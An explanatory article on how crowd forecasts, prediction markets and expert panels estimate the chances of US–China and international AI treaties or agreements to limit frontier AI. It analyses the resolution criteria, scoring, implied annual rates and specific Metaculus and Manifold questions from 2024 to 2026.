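# Crowd and expert forecasts of international and US–China agreements on AI

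## How a forecasting question about an AI agreement works

Since 2024, forecasting websites, betting exchanges and panels of experts have published probabilities that governments will reach agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these forecasts concern the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI development. The agreements range from an emergency contact line between officials to a treaty that would cap how powerful AI systems may become. Each probability belongs to a forecasting question, which is a question about a future event with a deadline and written rules for deciding the answer.

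Those rules matter more in diplomacy than in most other subjects of forecasting. Officials certify the winner of an election, and a statistics office publishes the rate of inflation. But two governments can reach an informal understanding, issue different accounts of their conversation and leave the text for another year. Whether this counts as an agreement depends on the definition the question writer set beforehand.

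### Who makes the forecasts

Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks its users to state a probability directly and to revise it as news comes in. Nobody stakes money, though some tournaments pay cash prizes to the most accurate users. The site's community prediction is the median (the middle value) of the users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. In a worked example on the site, three users forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the community prediction is 60%. When the user at 60% withdraws, the prediction drops to 50%, halfway between the remaining two, although nothing about the event has changed. With three hundred forecasters, one withdrawal would hardly change the median. A community prediction therefore means little without the number of forecasters and the date it was read.

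Good Judgment Open, or GJ Open, works in a similar way. It grew out of the Good Judgment Project, a research programme on the accuracy of crowds. According to GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, its published consensus is the mean of the most recent 40% of forecasts. The choice of average matters when opinions are far apart. For example, the mean of 80%, 60% and 20% is 53%, while the median is 60%. GJ Open also carries each forecast forward daily until the forecaster changes it, and it does not let forecasters withdraw.

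The research organisation RAND has closed a third crowd forecasting site, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, but keeps a read-only archive of it. RAND ran the site, the successor to two university programmes called INFER and Foretell, for analysts, subject experts and members of the public. The archive covers 3,433 forecasters and 298 scored questions on geopolitics, technology and policy.

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Polymarket pays $1 for each winning share and nothing for a losing one, and Kalshi's *Market Settlement* gives the same terms for its contracts. A trader who pays 12 cents for a Yes share breaks even on average if the event has a 12% chance, so observers read the price as a probability. This probability is approximate because market prices are biased, especially for unlikely events with distant deadlines. Kalshi is a federally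 regulated exchange in the United States that earns its income from transaction fees and takes no side in the bets. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column on forecasting, explained in January 2026 that Polymarket had operated offshore for most of its history and could offer more questions on wars and diplomacy, which American regulators disliked. At that time, sport made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's.

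Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money. New users receive 1,000 units of a currency called mana, which they cannot turn into cash. Anyone may open a market on any question, so the questions vary widely and some have very few traders. In a market with little trading, one large bet can move the price a long way, so a report of any market price should include the number of traders or the amount traded.

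Expert panels are smaller than forecasting crowds. An organiser, often a research institute, recruits specialists and sometimes superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. It asks them all the same questions and usually publishes the median answer. Panel members answer once or every few months, so a survey from before a summit cannot reflect what happened at it.

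### Resolution criteria, annulment and conditional questions

A question's resolution criteria are the written rules that determine whether it resolves Yes or No. For example, they might read, "Resolves Yes if, before 1 January 2030, the governments of the United States and China both sign a written agreement that limits the training of AI systems, according to an official publication of either government." Under these criteria, a friendly press conference would not count because nothing was signed. A signed agreement to share safety research would not count because it does not limit training, and an agreement signed on 2 January 2030 would be too late.

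Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. Its administrators resolve questions by the criteria alone, and a question's background text cannot override them. Polymarket likewise tells its users to read the rules before they trade, since the title only describes the question. However, the short title is the part that circulates in news reports and on social media, and it often suggests more than the rules require. Under Metaculus' *question checklist*, writers should check that the headline makes neither a stronger nor a weaker claim than the criteria.

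Who applies the rules depends on the platform. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, the exchange determines the result from the source named in the contract. On Manifold, the user who opened the market decides, and moderators overrule that user only in exceptional cases. On Polymarket, anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and others then have two hours to dispute it. After two disputes, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on the outcome.

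A vote of that kind went wrong over the minerals agreement between the United States and Ukraine in early 2025. In February the two governments seemed to have agreed, but the voters decided that this was not a full agreement, and the apparent deal then collapsed. In March, according to Astral Codex Ten, holders of Yes shares tried again when few voters were paying attention, arguing that the February announcement had counted after all, and pushed the vote towards Yes. The column describes this as the only case its writer knows of in which the voting system broke down, as opposed to voters honestly disagreeing about wording. Questions about AI diplomacy could have the same problem, since governments may well announce agreements before they have settled the texts.

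Some questions never receive a Yes or a No. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, for instance because news reports conflict. It annuls a question, or cancels it without an answer or a score, when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed. For example, Metaculus might annul a question about which of two planned summits will produce the longer statement on AI if neither summit took place. Manifold's equivalent is to resolve the question as "N/A" and return traders' stakes.

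In a conditional question, forecasters predict one event assuming that another does or does not happen. An example is "If an AI accident kills more than 100 people before 2028, will the United States and China sign an AI agreement before 2030?" Metaculus presents such questions in pairs, with one forecast assuming the accident happens and one assuming it does not. Once it is known whether the accident happened, the site annuls the forecast that rested on the false assumption and later scores the other. GJ Open voids a conditional question if its condition is not met.

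The two forecasts in a conditional pair can be combined with the chance of the condition to give an overall forecast. Suppose forecasters put the chance of an agreement at 15% with the accident and 5% without it, and the chance of the accident at 10%. The overall chance of an agreement is then 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 5% = 6%. These forecasts don't show that the accident would triple the chance of an agreement, because accidents may be more likely when AI progress is fast, and fast progress might lead governments to negotiate even without an accident.

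A question with a deadline, such as "Will they sign before 2030?", can resolve Yes on any day before the deadline but can resolve No only when the deadline arrives. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a question about a Moon landing to show how forecasters could exploit this by forecasting close to 100% at the start, when the question cannot yet resolve No, and lowering the figure near the end. To prevent this, Metaculus counts the days between an early resolution and the planned closing date as zeros in the average score.

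### From talks to a verified treaty

"Will the US and China agree on AI?" is too vague to forecast because "agree" could mean at least seven different things. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Step | What the two governments have done | Question that this step would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | Officials have met to discuss AI | Will they hold official talks on AI? |
| Incident channel | They have named contacts, or opened a line, for warnings about AI accidents | Will a dedicated AI channel operate? |
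| Oral understanding | Leaders have accepted a principle in conversation, with no common text | Will both governments confirm a shared commitment? |
| Joint statement | They have published one text that both endorse, without legal force | Will they issue a joint text on AI? |
| Signed treaty | Authorised representatives have signed a text meant to create legal obligations | Will they sign a binding agreement? |
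| Ratified treaty | Each state has completed the formal steps to bind itself | Will the agreement enter into force? |
| Treaty with verified limits | They have accepted limits on AI and a means of checking compliance | Will verified limits be in force? |

Suppose the US and Chinese presidents hold a summit and promise each other early warning of serious AI accidents. Their staffs publish a joint statement praising cooperation on AI safety and schedule the first expert meeting for the following spring. The day after the summit, the questions about an oral understanding and a joint statement resolve Yes. The question about an incident channel stays open because the two sides have promised warnings but not yet set up a working line for them. The question about talks may also stay open if its criteria require a meeting devoted to AI. Questions about a treaty stay open too. A newspaper could fairly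 print "US and China agree on AI", but this would not show that a 3% forecast for a signed treaty was wrong.

The steps in the table are therefore only loosely ordered, since only some of them require an earlier one. Two states that negotiate a treaty between themselves must sign it before they ratify it, so the probability of ratification by a given date cannot exceed the probability of signature by that date. A joint statement and an incident channel, however, can each come without the other. Platforms do not necessarily enforce these logical limits. Metaculus computes the community prediction for each part of a question group separately, so inconsistent probabilities can remain until users correct them.

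Oral understandings are the hardest agreements for a question's resolver to judge. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. There was no treaty text, and each side published its own account. If one government announced a similar understanding on AI and the other stayed silent, a question that accepts a statement from either government might resolve Yes, while one that requires statements from both might resolve No. If the understanding were secret, the question would almost certainly resolve No even though an agreement existed.

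For treaties, the important distinction is between signature and ratification. Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999, and the United States has never ratified it. The US Constitution requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present for a treaty. Presidents also make many executive agreements without that vote, and these can still bind the country under international law. A question that requires a "treaty" in the constitutional sense is therefore much harder to satisfy than one that accepts any binding agreement. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements, and its approval is easier to get for a leader who already controls the party.

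A treaty can be legally binding without being verified. The Biological Weapons Convention has bound its members since 1975 without a system of inspections, whereas the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's sites. An AI treaty with verified limits would need something comparable, perhaps access to the data centres where companies train their systems. Negotiators would have to agree on both the limits and the access, and access may be harder to agree on.

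Two forecasts with the same headline can also differ simply because one question counts earlier statements and the other requires a new one. GJ Open normally counts only events after a question's launch, and a well-written question on any platform makes clear whether an earlier statement is enough.

### Base rates, annual rates and scores

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Suppose rival powers have opened talks on a dangerous new technology 20 times, and 3 of those talks led to a signed agreement within five years. The base rate is 3 in 20, or 15%. Joseph Matveyenko was the most accurate forecaster in a RAND tournament that ran from May to September. According to RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, he starts from historical data of this sort and then builds a quantitative model on top.

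The 20 cases make up the reference class, the set of past events from which the base rate comes. The choice of reference class can matter more than anything else in the forecast. If only 5 of the 20 cases involved nuclear weapons and 2 of those 5 ended in an agreement, the narrower class gives a base rate of 40%. Neither class is wrong, and forecasters often give different numbers because they disagree about which one AI resembles.

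Deadlines vary as well, and an annual rate puts forecasts with different deadlines on one scale. Let p be the probability of the event within T years and r the probability in any single year, provided that it has not happened yet. If r stays the same throughout, the chance that nothing happens in T years is (1 − r)^T. That must equal 1 − p, so

r = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T).

A forecast of 20% over five years implies an annual probability of r = 1 − 0.8^(1/5), or about 4.4%. The base rate of 15% over five years comes to about 3.2% a year, so this forecaster considers an agreement somewhat more likely than the base rate implies. Dividing 20% by five gives a similar answer, 4%, but this shortcut fails for high probabilities. A forecast of 90% over five years is equivalent to about 37% a year, while dividing by five gives 18%. The number of years, T, is counted from the day of the forecast, not from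 the day the question opened. The formula also assumes that the probability is the same every year, which is false when a summit or a change of president falls within the period. The annual rate is therefore useful for comparing forecasts, but it is not a prediction about any particular year.

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from the outcome. It is the square of the difference between them, with the outcome written as 1 for Yes and 0 for No:

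Brier score = (forecast − outcome)².

A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. GJ Open adds up the squared errors for Yes and for No, so its scale runs from 0 to 2. In its example, a 70% forecast for an event that then happens scores 0.18, compared with 0.09 by the formula above. Comparing scores without checking which version each source uses can make a good forecaster look worse than they are.

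Metaculus ranks its users with a different measure, the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Higher is better, and a perfect forecast scores 0. Both measures are "proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they actually believe. The measures differ most for probabilities near 0% or 100%, where forecasts on many treaty questions fall. A user who lowers a forecast from 1% to 0.1% gains 0.009 on the logarithmic score if no treaty comes and loses 2.3 if one does. The same change improves the Brier score by about 0.0001 if no treaty comes and worsens it by about 0.02 if one does.

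## Metaculus's questions on a US–China AI treaty

In March 2024 two groups of questions about a US–China treaty on AI opened on Metaculus. One is about whether the two countries will sign such a treaty, and the other is about whether they will be party to one, meaning they have accepted legal obligations under it. Each group has separate questions with deadlines of 2025, 2030, 2035 and 2040. Both belong to *Forecasting AI Futures*, a Metaculus community that the user anestrandalvin moderates. In October 2025 the signing group had 26 forecasters and the party group had 22. The most popular question in the community at about that time, on when AI systems will write programs that can themselves program AI, had 627.

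### What would count as a treaty

For each of its four years, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* requires both the US and China to have signed before that year. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) describes the treaty in the same way but requires both countries to be bound by it.

The word "any" in the titles covers more than a pact between Washington and Beijing. A United Nations treaty open to every country would also fit, provided that both countries joined. Because the titles say "controls or monitors", a treaty could also qualify by monitoring AI development without controlling it. For example, the wording would cover a treaty that required each government to report its largest training runs to an international agency but did not cap their size. In this respect, the groups' condition is easier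 to meet than that of the question on an agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029, which 144 forecasters on Metaculus put at 9% on 4 June 2026.

The word "treaty" rules out most of what governments do about AI, such as joint statements, expert meetings and contact channels. The Trump–Xi summits of 2026 could therefore settle these questions only by producing a treaty. The questions also specify "AI development", so if a treaty regulated how armies or election campaigns may use AI, a resolver would have to decide whether it also controlled development.

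In November 2023 the US and Chinese governments recognised the need for formal talks on AI, and their officials first met for this purpose in Geneva six months later. In November 2024, during the questions' first year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes this agreement as the most significant result of a year of contacts with modest outcomes. The agreement was not a treaty, and it concerned the command of nuclear weapons rather than the development of AI. Metaculus resolved the 2025 part of the party group as No on 1 January 2025.

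The signing title refers to what will happen "before" each year, while the party title refers to being party "in" each year. Since the party group's 2025 part ended on the first day of 2025, its 2030 deadline most likely means 1 January 2030.

### The forecasts from 2024 to 2026

The table gives the available readings of the community predictions by date. A span of months means the reading comes from some day within it. Dashes mark missing figures.

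| Group | Date of reading | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | December 2024 | 1% | 35% | 58% | 70% | – |
| Signing | 22 January 2025 | 1% | 35% | 59% | 71% | 19 |
| Signing | August–October 2025 | – | 26% | 40% | 50% | 26 |
| Signing (probably) | 4 June 2026 | No | 12% | 36% | 45% | 31 |
| Party | 8 October 2024 | 1% | 20% | 30% | 37% | – |
| Party | July 2025 | No | 19% | 30% | 40% | – |
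| Party | October 2025 | No | 16% | 25% | – | 22 |
| Party | August–November 2025 | No | 17% | 26% | 36% | – |

Metaculus listed the June 2026 reading under the short title "US-China AI Treaty", which could refer to either group. The listing had one comment and 31 forecasters. A few months earlier, the signing group had one comment and 26 forecasters, while the party group already had three comments. The listing is therefore almost certainly the signing group, unless users deleted comments from the party group.

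If so, the crowd has become much more doubtful about a signature before 2030. Its forecast fell from 35% to 26% during 2025 and then to 12% by June 2026. A forecast with a fixed deadline should drop somewhat as the deadline approaches, because less time remains for the event to occur. The January 2025 forecast of 35% implies a chance of about 8.3% a year. At that rate, the forecast would have been about 27% in June 2026, so the passage of time explains less than half of the fall.

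In the party group, by contrast, the shorter time remaining explains almost all of the drop in the 2030 forecast from 20% in October 2024 to 16% in October 2025. The 20% forecast implies a chance of about 4.2% a year, and at that rate the forecast a year later should have been 16%, which is what Metaculus displayed. The same calculation gives 27% for 2035, where the actual forecast was 25% or 26%, and 34% for 2040, where it was 36%.

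The signing forecast may have fallen further because of the change of government in Washington. Sandia National Laboratories noted in April 2025 that Donald Trump's administration put innovation first and aimed to keep regulation from holding back the industry. But that should have lowered the party forecast too, and it hardly did. Another possible explanation is a change in who was answering. At least 12 of the 31 people counted in June 2026 had not yet made a forecast in January 2025. Because recent forecasts count for more, a dozen sceptical newcomers could have lowered the community prediction even if none of the original 19 changed their minds. With so few forecasters, it's hard to tell the two explanations apart.

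### Does a falling annual rate make sense?

The four deadlines in each group make it possible to work out how likely forecasters thought a treaty was in each period. For the time up to 2030, the annual-rate formula applies directly. From 8 October 2024 to 1 January 2030 is 5.23 years, so the party forecast of 20% gives

r = 1 − 0.8^(1/5.23), or about 4.2% a year.

Rounding the period to five years gives 4.4%. For the later periods the calculation has to leave out the futures in which a treaty has already come. Out of 100 imagined futures, the forecasts left 80 without a treaty at the start of 2030 and 70 without one at the start of 2035. The yearly rate that reduces 80 to 70 over five years is

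r = 1 − (70/80)^(1/5), or about 2.6% a year.

Between 2035 and 2040, the forecast chance of no treaty falls from 70% to 63%, a decline of about 2.1% a year. The 1% forecast for 2025 also fits the early part of this pattern. Forecasters gave it with only 85 days left, and 1% over 85 days is about 4.2% a year. The fit may be luck, since a displayed 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which would imply anything from 2.1% to 6.3% a year.

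The decline seems strange at first. One might expect the annual chance to rise, because treaties take years to negotiate and AI systems will presumably be more powerful, and worry governments more, in 2037 than in 2027.

A forecaster can still have a falling annual rate without making a mistake. Suppose she thinks there is a 45% chance that Washington and Beijing are capable of agreeing on such a treaty and, if they are, a 10.6% chance each year that they do. Her forecasts would then be 20% for 2030, 31% for 2035 and 37% for 2040, almost the same as the crowd's. Her annual rate falls even if conditions for a treaty don't worsen, because each year without one is evidence that the two governments cannot agree. If there is no treaty by 2030, she lowers her estimate that they are capable of agreeing from 45% to 31%, and if there is still none by 2035, she lowers it to 21%.

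Forecasters who expect very powerful AI within a few years have another reason to think the most likely time for a treaty is early, because they would expect governments to either act while they can still shape the technology or miss the opportunity. Those who expect slower progress should favour the 2030s.

In the signing group, only the reading of August–October 2025 shows a similarly steady decline, as the rates below make clear.

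| Reading | Until 2030 | 2030 to 2035 | 2035 to 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party, 8 October 2024 | 4.2% a year | 2.6% a year | 2.1% a year |
| Party, July 2025 | 4.6% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Signing, 22 January 2025 | 8.3% | 8.8% | 6.7% |
| Signing, August–October 2025 | 6.6–6.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| Signing (probably), 4 June 2026 | 3.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

By June 2026, the most likely period for a signature had moved to the early 2030s, with an implied rate nearly double that of the preceding years. A plausible explanation is that Trump's term ends in January 2029, which leaves a new president less than a year to sign anything before the 2030 deadline but a full term before the 2035 one. Users may equally have lowered their 2030 forecast after reading the news without updating their forecasts for the later deadlines.

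Differences of half a percentage point between these rates mean little. If the October 2024 party forecast for 2040 had been 40% instead of 37%, the rate for 2035 to 2040 would have been 3.0%, and the decline would have stopped in 2035. In July 2025 the party forecast for 2040 was 40%, and the decline did stop in 2035.

### Why being party is less likely than signing

In autumn 2025, Metaculus put the chance that the US and China would sign an AI treaty before 2030 at 26%, and the chance that they would be party to one before 2030 at 16%. For 2035, the figures were 40% and 25%.

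Ratification is the obvious explanation. The US and China both signed the 1996 nuclear test ban, but neither has ratified it, so a question about signing would have resolved Yes in 1996, while a question about becoming a party would still not have resolved Yes. Other treaties are ratified, but slowly. Both countries signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 and ratified it in April 1997.

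In autumn 2025, the crowd seems to have expected such a delay. It gave a 25% chance of being party by 2035, about the same as the 26% chance of having signed by 2030, and a 36% chance of being party by 2040, a little below the 40% chance of having signed by 2035. A lag of about five years between signature and ratification would produce roughly this pattern.

The earlier explanations fit less well. If delay were the main cause, the gap should narrow at later deadlines, since a treaty signed in the late 2020s would have plenty of time to pass the US Senate by 2040. But the October 2024 forecasts for being party to a treaty were 57% as high as the January 2025 forecasts for signing one at the 2030 deadline, 51% at the 2035 deadline and 52% at the 2040 deadline. This implies that forecasters expected nearly half of all signed treaties never to take effect, as the test ban treaty still has not.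 That is possible, given that the Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote, but it would be a pessimistic view of treaties that a president had thought worth signing, especially as an executive agreement needs no such vote.

The other explanation is that different people answered the two questions, which had 26 and 22 forecasters when they were listed together. Many users may have answered only one. Two random samples of about 20 people with widely spread opinions will often have medians ten points apart. The gap most likely comes partly from ratification and partly from the small samples, so the ratio between the forecasts is a poor guide to the chance that the Senate would approve an AI treaty.

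A country can become party to an existing treaty without signing it, through a procedure called accession. China, for example, acceded in 1997 to the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the standard reference on what makes a country a party. The United States signed the convention in 1970 but never ratified it. If China joined an AI treaty by accession, a question about becoming a party could resolve Yes while a question about signing, read strictly, resolved No.

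A country can also stop being party. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines how treaties limiting AI could end, and treats the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as perhaps the closest precedent. That treaty was to last 15 years, with agreed five-year extensions possible, and either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. A similar AI treaty could enter into force in 2031 and end by 2034. The chance of being party could therefore in principle fall from one date to the next, unlike the chance of having signed, and the annual rates above do not account for this.

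### The 2025 deadline and the TikTok question

Only the 2025 question in the party group has resolved. Metaculus gave the community a baseline score of 98.2 for it, on a scale where a 50% forecast scores 0 and complete certainty in the right answer scores 100. The formula for a Yes-or-No question is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome, so a score of 98.2 corresponds to p = 98.8%. The community therefore gave a treaty an average chance of about 1.2% over the nine and a half months. Its peer score, which compares the community prediction with those of individual forecasters, was only 1.0, because almost everybody had expected a No and the median was barely better than the typical forecast.

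A No resolution after less than ten months is very weak evidence about the later deadlines. Someone who gave a treaty a 1% chance by 2040 and someone who gave it a 70% chance could both have given 1% for 2025.

Metaculus also included a question with the short title "US-China AI Treaty?" in its Conditional Cup, a tournament of conditional questions. The condition was a US ban or forced sale of the video app TikTok. After years of pressure in Congress, a law enacted in April 2024 required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or face a ban.

 

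Biden signed that law on 24 April 2024. Eleven forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of an AI treaty at 1% if a ban or forced sale happened and 5% if not. The condition resolved Yes, so Metaculus annulled the treaty question for the case without a ban or sale. The other treaty question resolved No. Both presumably used the 2025 deadline, since it is the only one that has passed.

The direction of the difference makes sense, because a government that forces the sale of a Chinese company's most successful product is unlikely to be negotiating a treaty with China at the same time. As with any conditional pair, the ban need not be the cause, since poor relations could explain both the ban and the lack of a treaty. The result cannot show whether the ban was the cause, because nobody will learn what would have happened without it.

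If the ban had a 50% chance, the two forecasts would combine to an overall chance of 3%. The main groups stood at 1% in late 2024, which is consistent with the two forecasts only if a ban or forced sale was almost certain, as it was after April 2024. But with such small numbers, the 11 forecasters may have used 5% only as a rough way of saying "very unlikely, but less so".

### The Council of Europe convention and other binding treaties

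A binding international treaty on AI already exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, and according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) it is the only one. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The United States signed it on the first day, as did the United Kingdom, Israel, the European Union and six other European countries, among them Norway. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025.

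The convention could not produce a Yes for either Metaculus group because China took no part in the negotiations and did not sign. It was also too late for the party group's 2025 deadline. It enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period, which begins once five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Even with five ratifications on the day it opened for signature, it could not have entered into force before 1 January 2025. The United States signed the convention, but signing alone does not make it a party.

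China could later accede to the convention without having signed it. Once the convention is in force, the Council of Europe can invite countries that did not help to draft it, if the existing parties agree unanimously. If China did join, it would also be unclear whether the convention "controls or monitors AI development". The convention requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities, or companies working for them, use AI. For other private companies, each party may choose how to address the risks. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is mostly exempt.

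A generous resolver might still count Article 16 as monitoring AI development, because it requires parties to have a framework for managing the risks of AI systems, including monitoring for harm. But *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* points out that Article 16 covers AI systems in general, not the capabilities of general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots and most current worries about powerful AI. Eight of the 20 jurisdictions in that survey negotiated or signed the convention, and none of them thereby took on a duty directed at such models. A treaty of this kind would be very different from what most people imagine when they read "US-China AI Treaty".

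The convention shows how broad questions on "any binding AI treaty" can mislead. One item in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026* is whether three or more countries will sign a legally binding AI treaty during the year. A treaty could meet that threshold without the United States or China, and without limiting any AI system. Manifold's *Will 1 or more countries ratify the TAISC AI Treaty* is stricter. It covers a specific proposal under which countries would set up a joint AI laboratory and an international commission, and would ban large training runs outside the laboratory's remit. A single country would be enough for a Yes, but it must formally ratify the treaty, not just sign it, and deposit the ratification document by the end of 2030.

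Forecasts for international bodies are higher than those for treaties. In October 2025 the Metaculus community gave a 40% chance that at least three G7 countries would take part in a new international organisation for AI safety before 2029, compared with 16% and 26% in the two US–China groups. Most of the difference is probably because such an organisation needs no Chinese participation and perhaps no treaty.

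In 2023, before the groups opened, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, held a workshop with about 20 technical experts, policy experts and professional forecasters. Their forecasts were also pessimistic about an international AI treaty that included the United States and China. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and the organisers warned that the forecasts had low to moderate resilience, meaning that new information could easily change them.

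The lowest of these forecasts is for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which diplomats have discussed for years. In October 2025, 48 forecasters on Metaculus's *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition* (2021) gave a 5% chance that the United States would sign one before 2031. That question does not require China to sign, and it allows a year more than the signing group's 2030 deadline, for which the forecast was 26%. Both forecasts can be right only if nearly all of the chance of a US–China treaty comes from agreements that do not ban these weapons.

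## Forecasts of an agreement to limit or halt frontier AI

The treaty questions on Metaculus could resolve Yes even if the United States and China agreed only to monitor AI development. Other questions require governments to restrain frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. One is whether the United States and China will agree before 2029 to limit frontier AI development. The Metaculus community prediction was 9% on 4 June 2026, based on 144 forecasters, more than four times as many as in the larger treaty group.

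### The question on an agreement before 2029

The title says "agreement" where the treaty groups say "treaty", which makes a Yes easier. If Donald Trump and Xi Jinping signed a joint statement promising to keep training runs below a certain size, that would be an agreement to limit frontier AI but not a treaty. The word "limit" makes a Yes harder, because monitoring alone would not be enough. The title doesn't mention enforcement, so on its face a promise that neither side could check would be enough, but whether an unwritten or unverified promise counted would depend on the resolution criteria.

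The question probably belongs to a series that Metaculus built on *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025. In the scenario, AI systems begin to automate AI research in 2027, and the United States and China enter an arms race. ChristianWilliams (2025) announced the series in *Forecast AI 2027* on 12 June 2025, and it had 16 questions by July 2026. Metaculus lists the 2029 question beside others on themes from the scenario, such as government control of AI companies and the American share of the world's AI computing power. Another question in that list, Metaculus' *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025), opened the day before the announcement. In one of the scenario's two endings, the United States and China make a deal in mid-2028, which would explain the question's deadline. If the question comes from the series, many of its forecasters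 may have arrived because the scenario interested them, and they may expect faster AI progress than other Metaculus users.

On 4 June 2026, with 2.58 years left, the 9% forecast of an agreement to limit frontier AI implied a chance of about 3.6% a year. The 12% forecast of a signing before 2030 implied 3.5% a year on the same day. In October 2025, the 16% forecast that both countries would be party to a treaty before 2030 implied about 4% a year. If the 3.6% rate continued for one more year, the chance of an agreement to limit frontier AI would reach 12% by 2030, the same as the signing forecast.

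The match is surprisingly close for questions with such different rules. The 2029 question is looser about form but stricter about content, and these differences may happen to cancel out. Forecasters may also have a general feeling that a serious US–China deal on AI has a 3–4% chance each year, and adjust it very little for the wording.

The June forecast was made more than three months before Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. If the implied chance of an agreement per year stayed the same, the forecast would have fallen to about 8% by early October and would reach about 7% by the end of November, when the two leaders are due to have met again. That drop would come from having less time left before the deadline, so it would not mean that the summits had disappointed forecasters. The deadline falls 19 days before Trump's term ends, so the forecast is almost entirely about what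 he and Xi will do. For comparison, 111 forecasters gave a 23% chance that the US government would take control of an American AI company or project by the same deadline.

### What the limits would be

The most detailed draft of such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the number of calculations in a run), require approval for runs above 10^22 and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. The coalition would also locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use. It would enforce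 the rules with export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, the disruption of forbidden projects.

The draft's upper threshold would prohibit new training runs on a scale that developers had already passed. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would be a hundred times higher than the draft's and would still "limit" frontier AI development in the ordinary sense of the word, so people who answer the 2029 question may have very different agreements in mind. Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt their draft soon and write that the political will does not yet exist.

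### Manifold's markets on a moratorium, extinction risk and a slowdown

Manifold's users have written more explicit rules, and the details change the odds considerably. The market *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* has a deadline of the end of 2033. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people can. On 25 March 2026 the price was 23%, with only nine traders.

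The market resolves Yes only if governments halt training beyond a defined threshold or impose limits strict enough to prevent AGI. The restriction must be "binding or enforced, not merely advisory", with a real means of enforcement such as inspections, chip controls or penalties. If it is unclear whether governments intend to enforce the moratorium, the market resolves No by default. A joint statement by Trump and Xi that relied on good faith might be enough for the 2029 Metaculus question, but not for this market.

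A moratorium can meet the participation requirement in two ways. The United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom can all adopt it, or "a subset of major technological powers" can adopt it and commit to enforcing it against everyone else, through sanctions or export controls backed by credible threats of escalation. An American-led coalition that halted its own largest training runs and threatened China until it did the same would meet the requirement. The market could therefore resolve Yes because of a confrontation with China, while every US–China question would resolve No.

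If the 3.6% annual rate from Metaculus lasted until the end of 2033, the chance of an agreement would be about 24%, almost the same as the market price. But a moratorium with enforcement should be much less likely than an agreement to limit frontier AI in some way. The market price is partly explained by the fact that a coalition without China would also count. The later deadline may also help explain it, because governments will probably take AGI more seriously as it approaches. On 20 June 2026, about 1,800 forecasters on Metaculus put the first general AI system in August 2033, within the market's period. The market price is weak evidence, however, because it comes from nine people betting play money.

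Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* is a collection of bets on events before 2027, managed by an AI system. When a user proposed a bet on a formal international slowdown of AI research, the AI system first defined this as an agreement between any two of eight powers: the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia, India and Japan. In the same reply, it rewrote the title to require "at least the United States and China", which is only one of the 28 possible pairs. The eight-power definition remained in the comments, so if France and Germany signed such an agreement, Manifold's moderators might have to choose between the title and the definition.

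The Manifold bet's rules also require the agreement to restrict frontier AI research in order to reduce extinction risks, "as stated in the agreement text". If Trump and Xi capped training runs over fears of cyberattacks on banks and power stations, Metaculus would probably count this as an agreement to limit frontier AI, but the Manifold bet would resolve No unless the text mentioned extinction.

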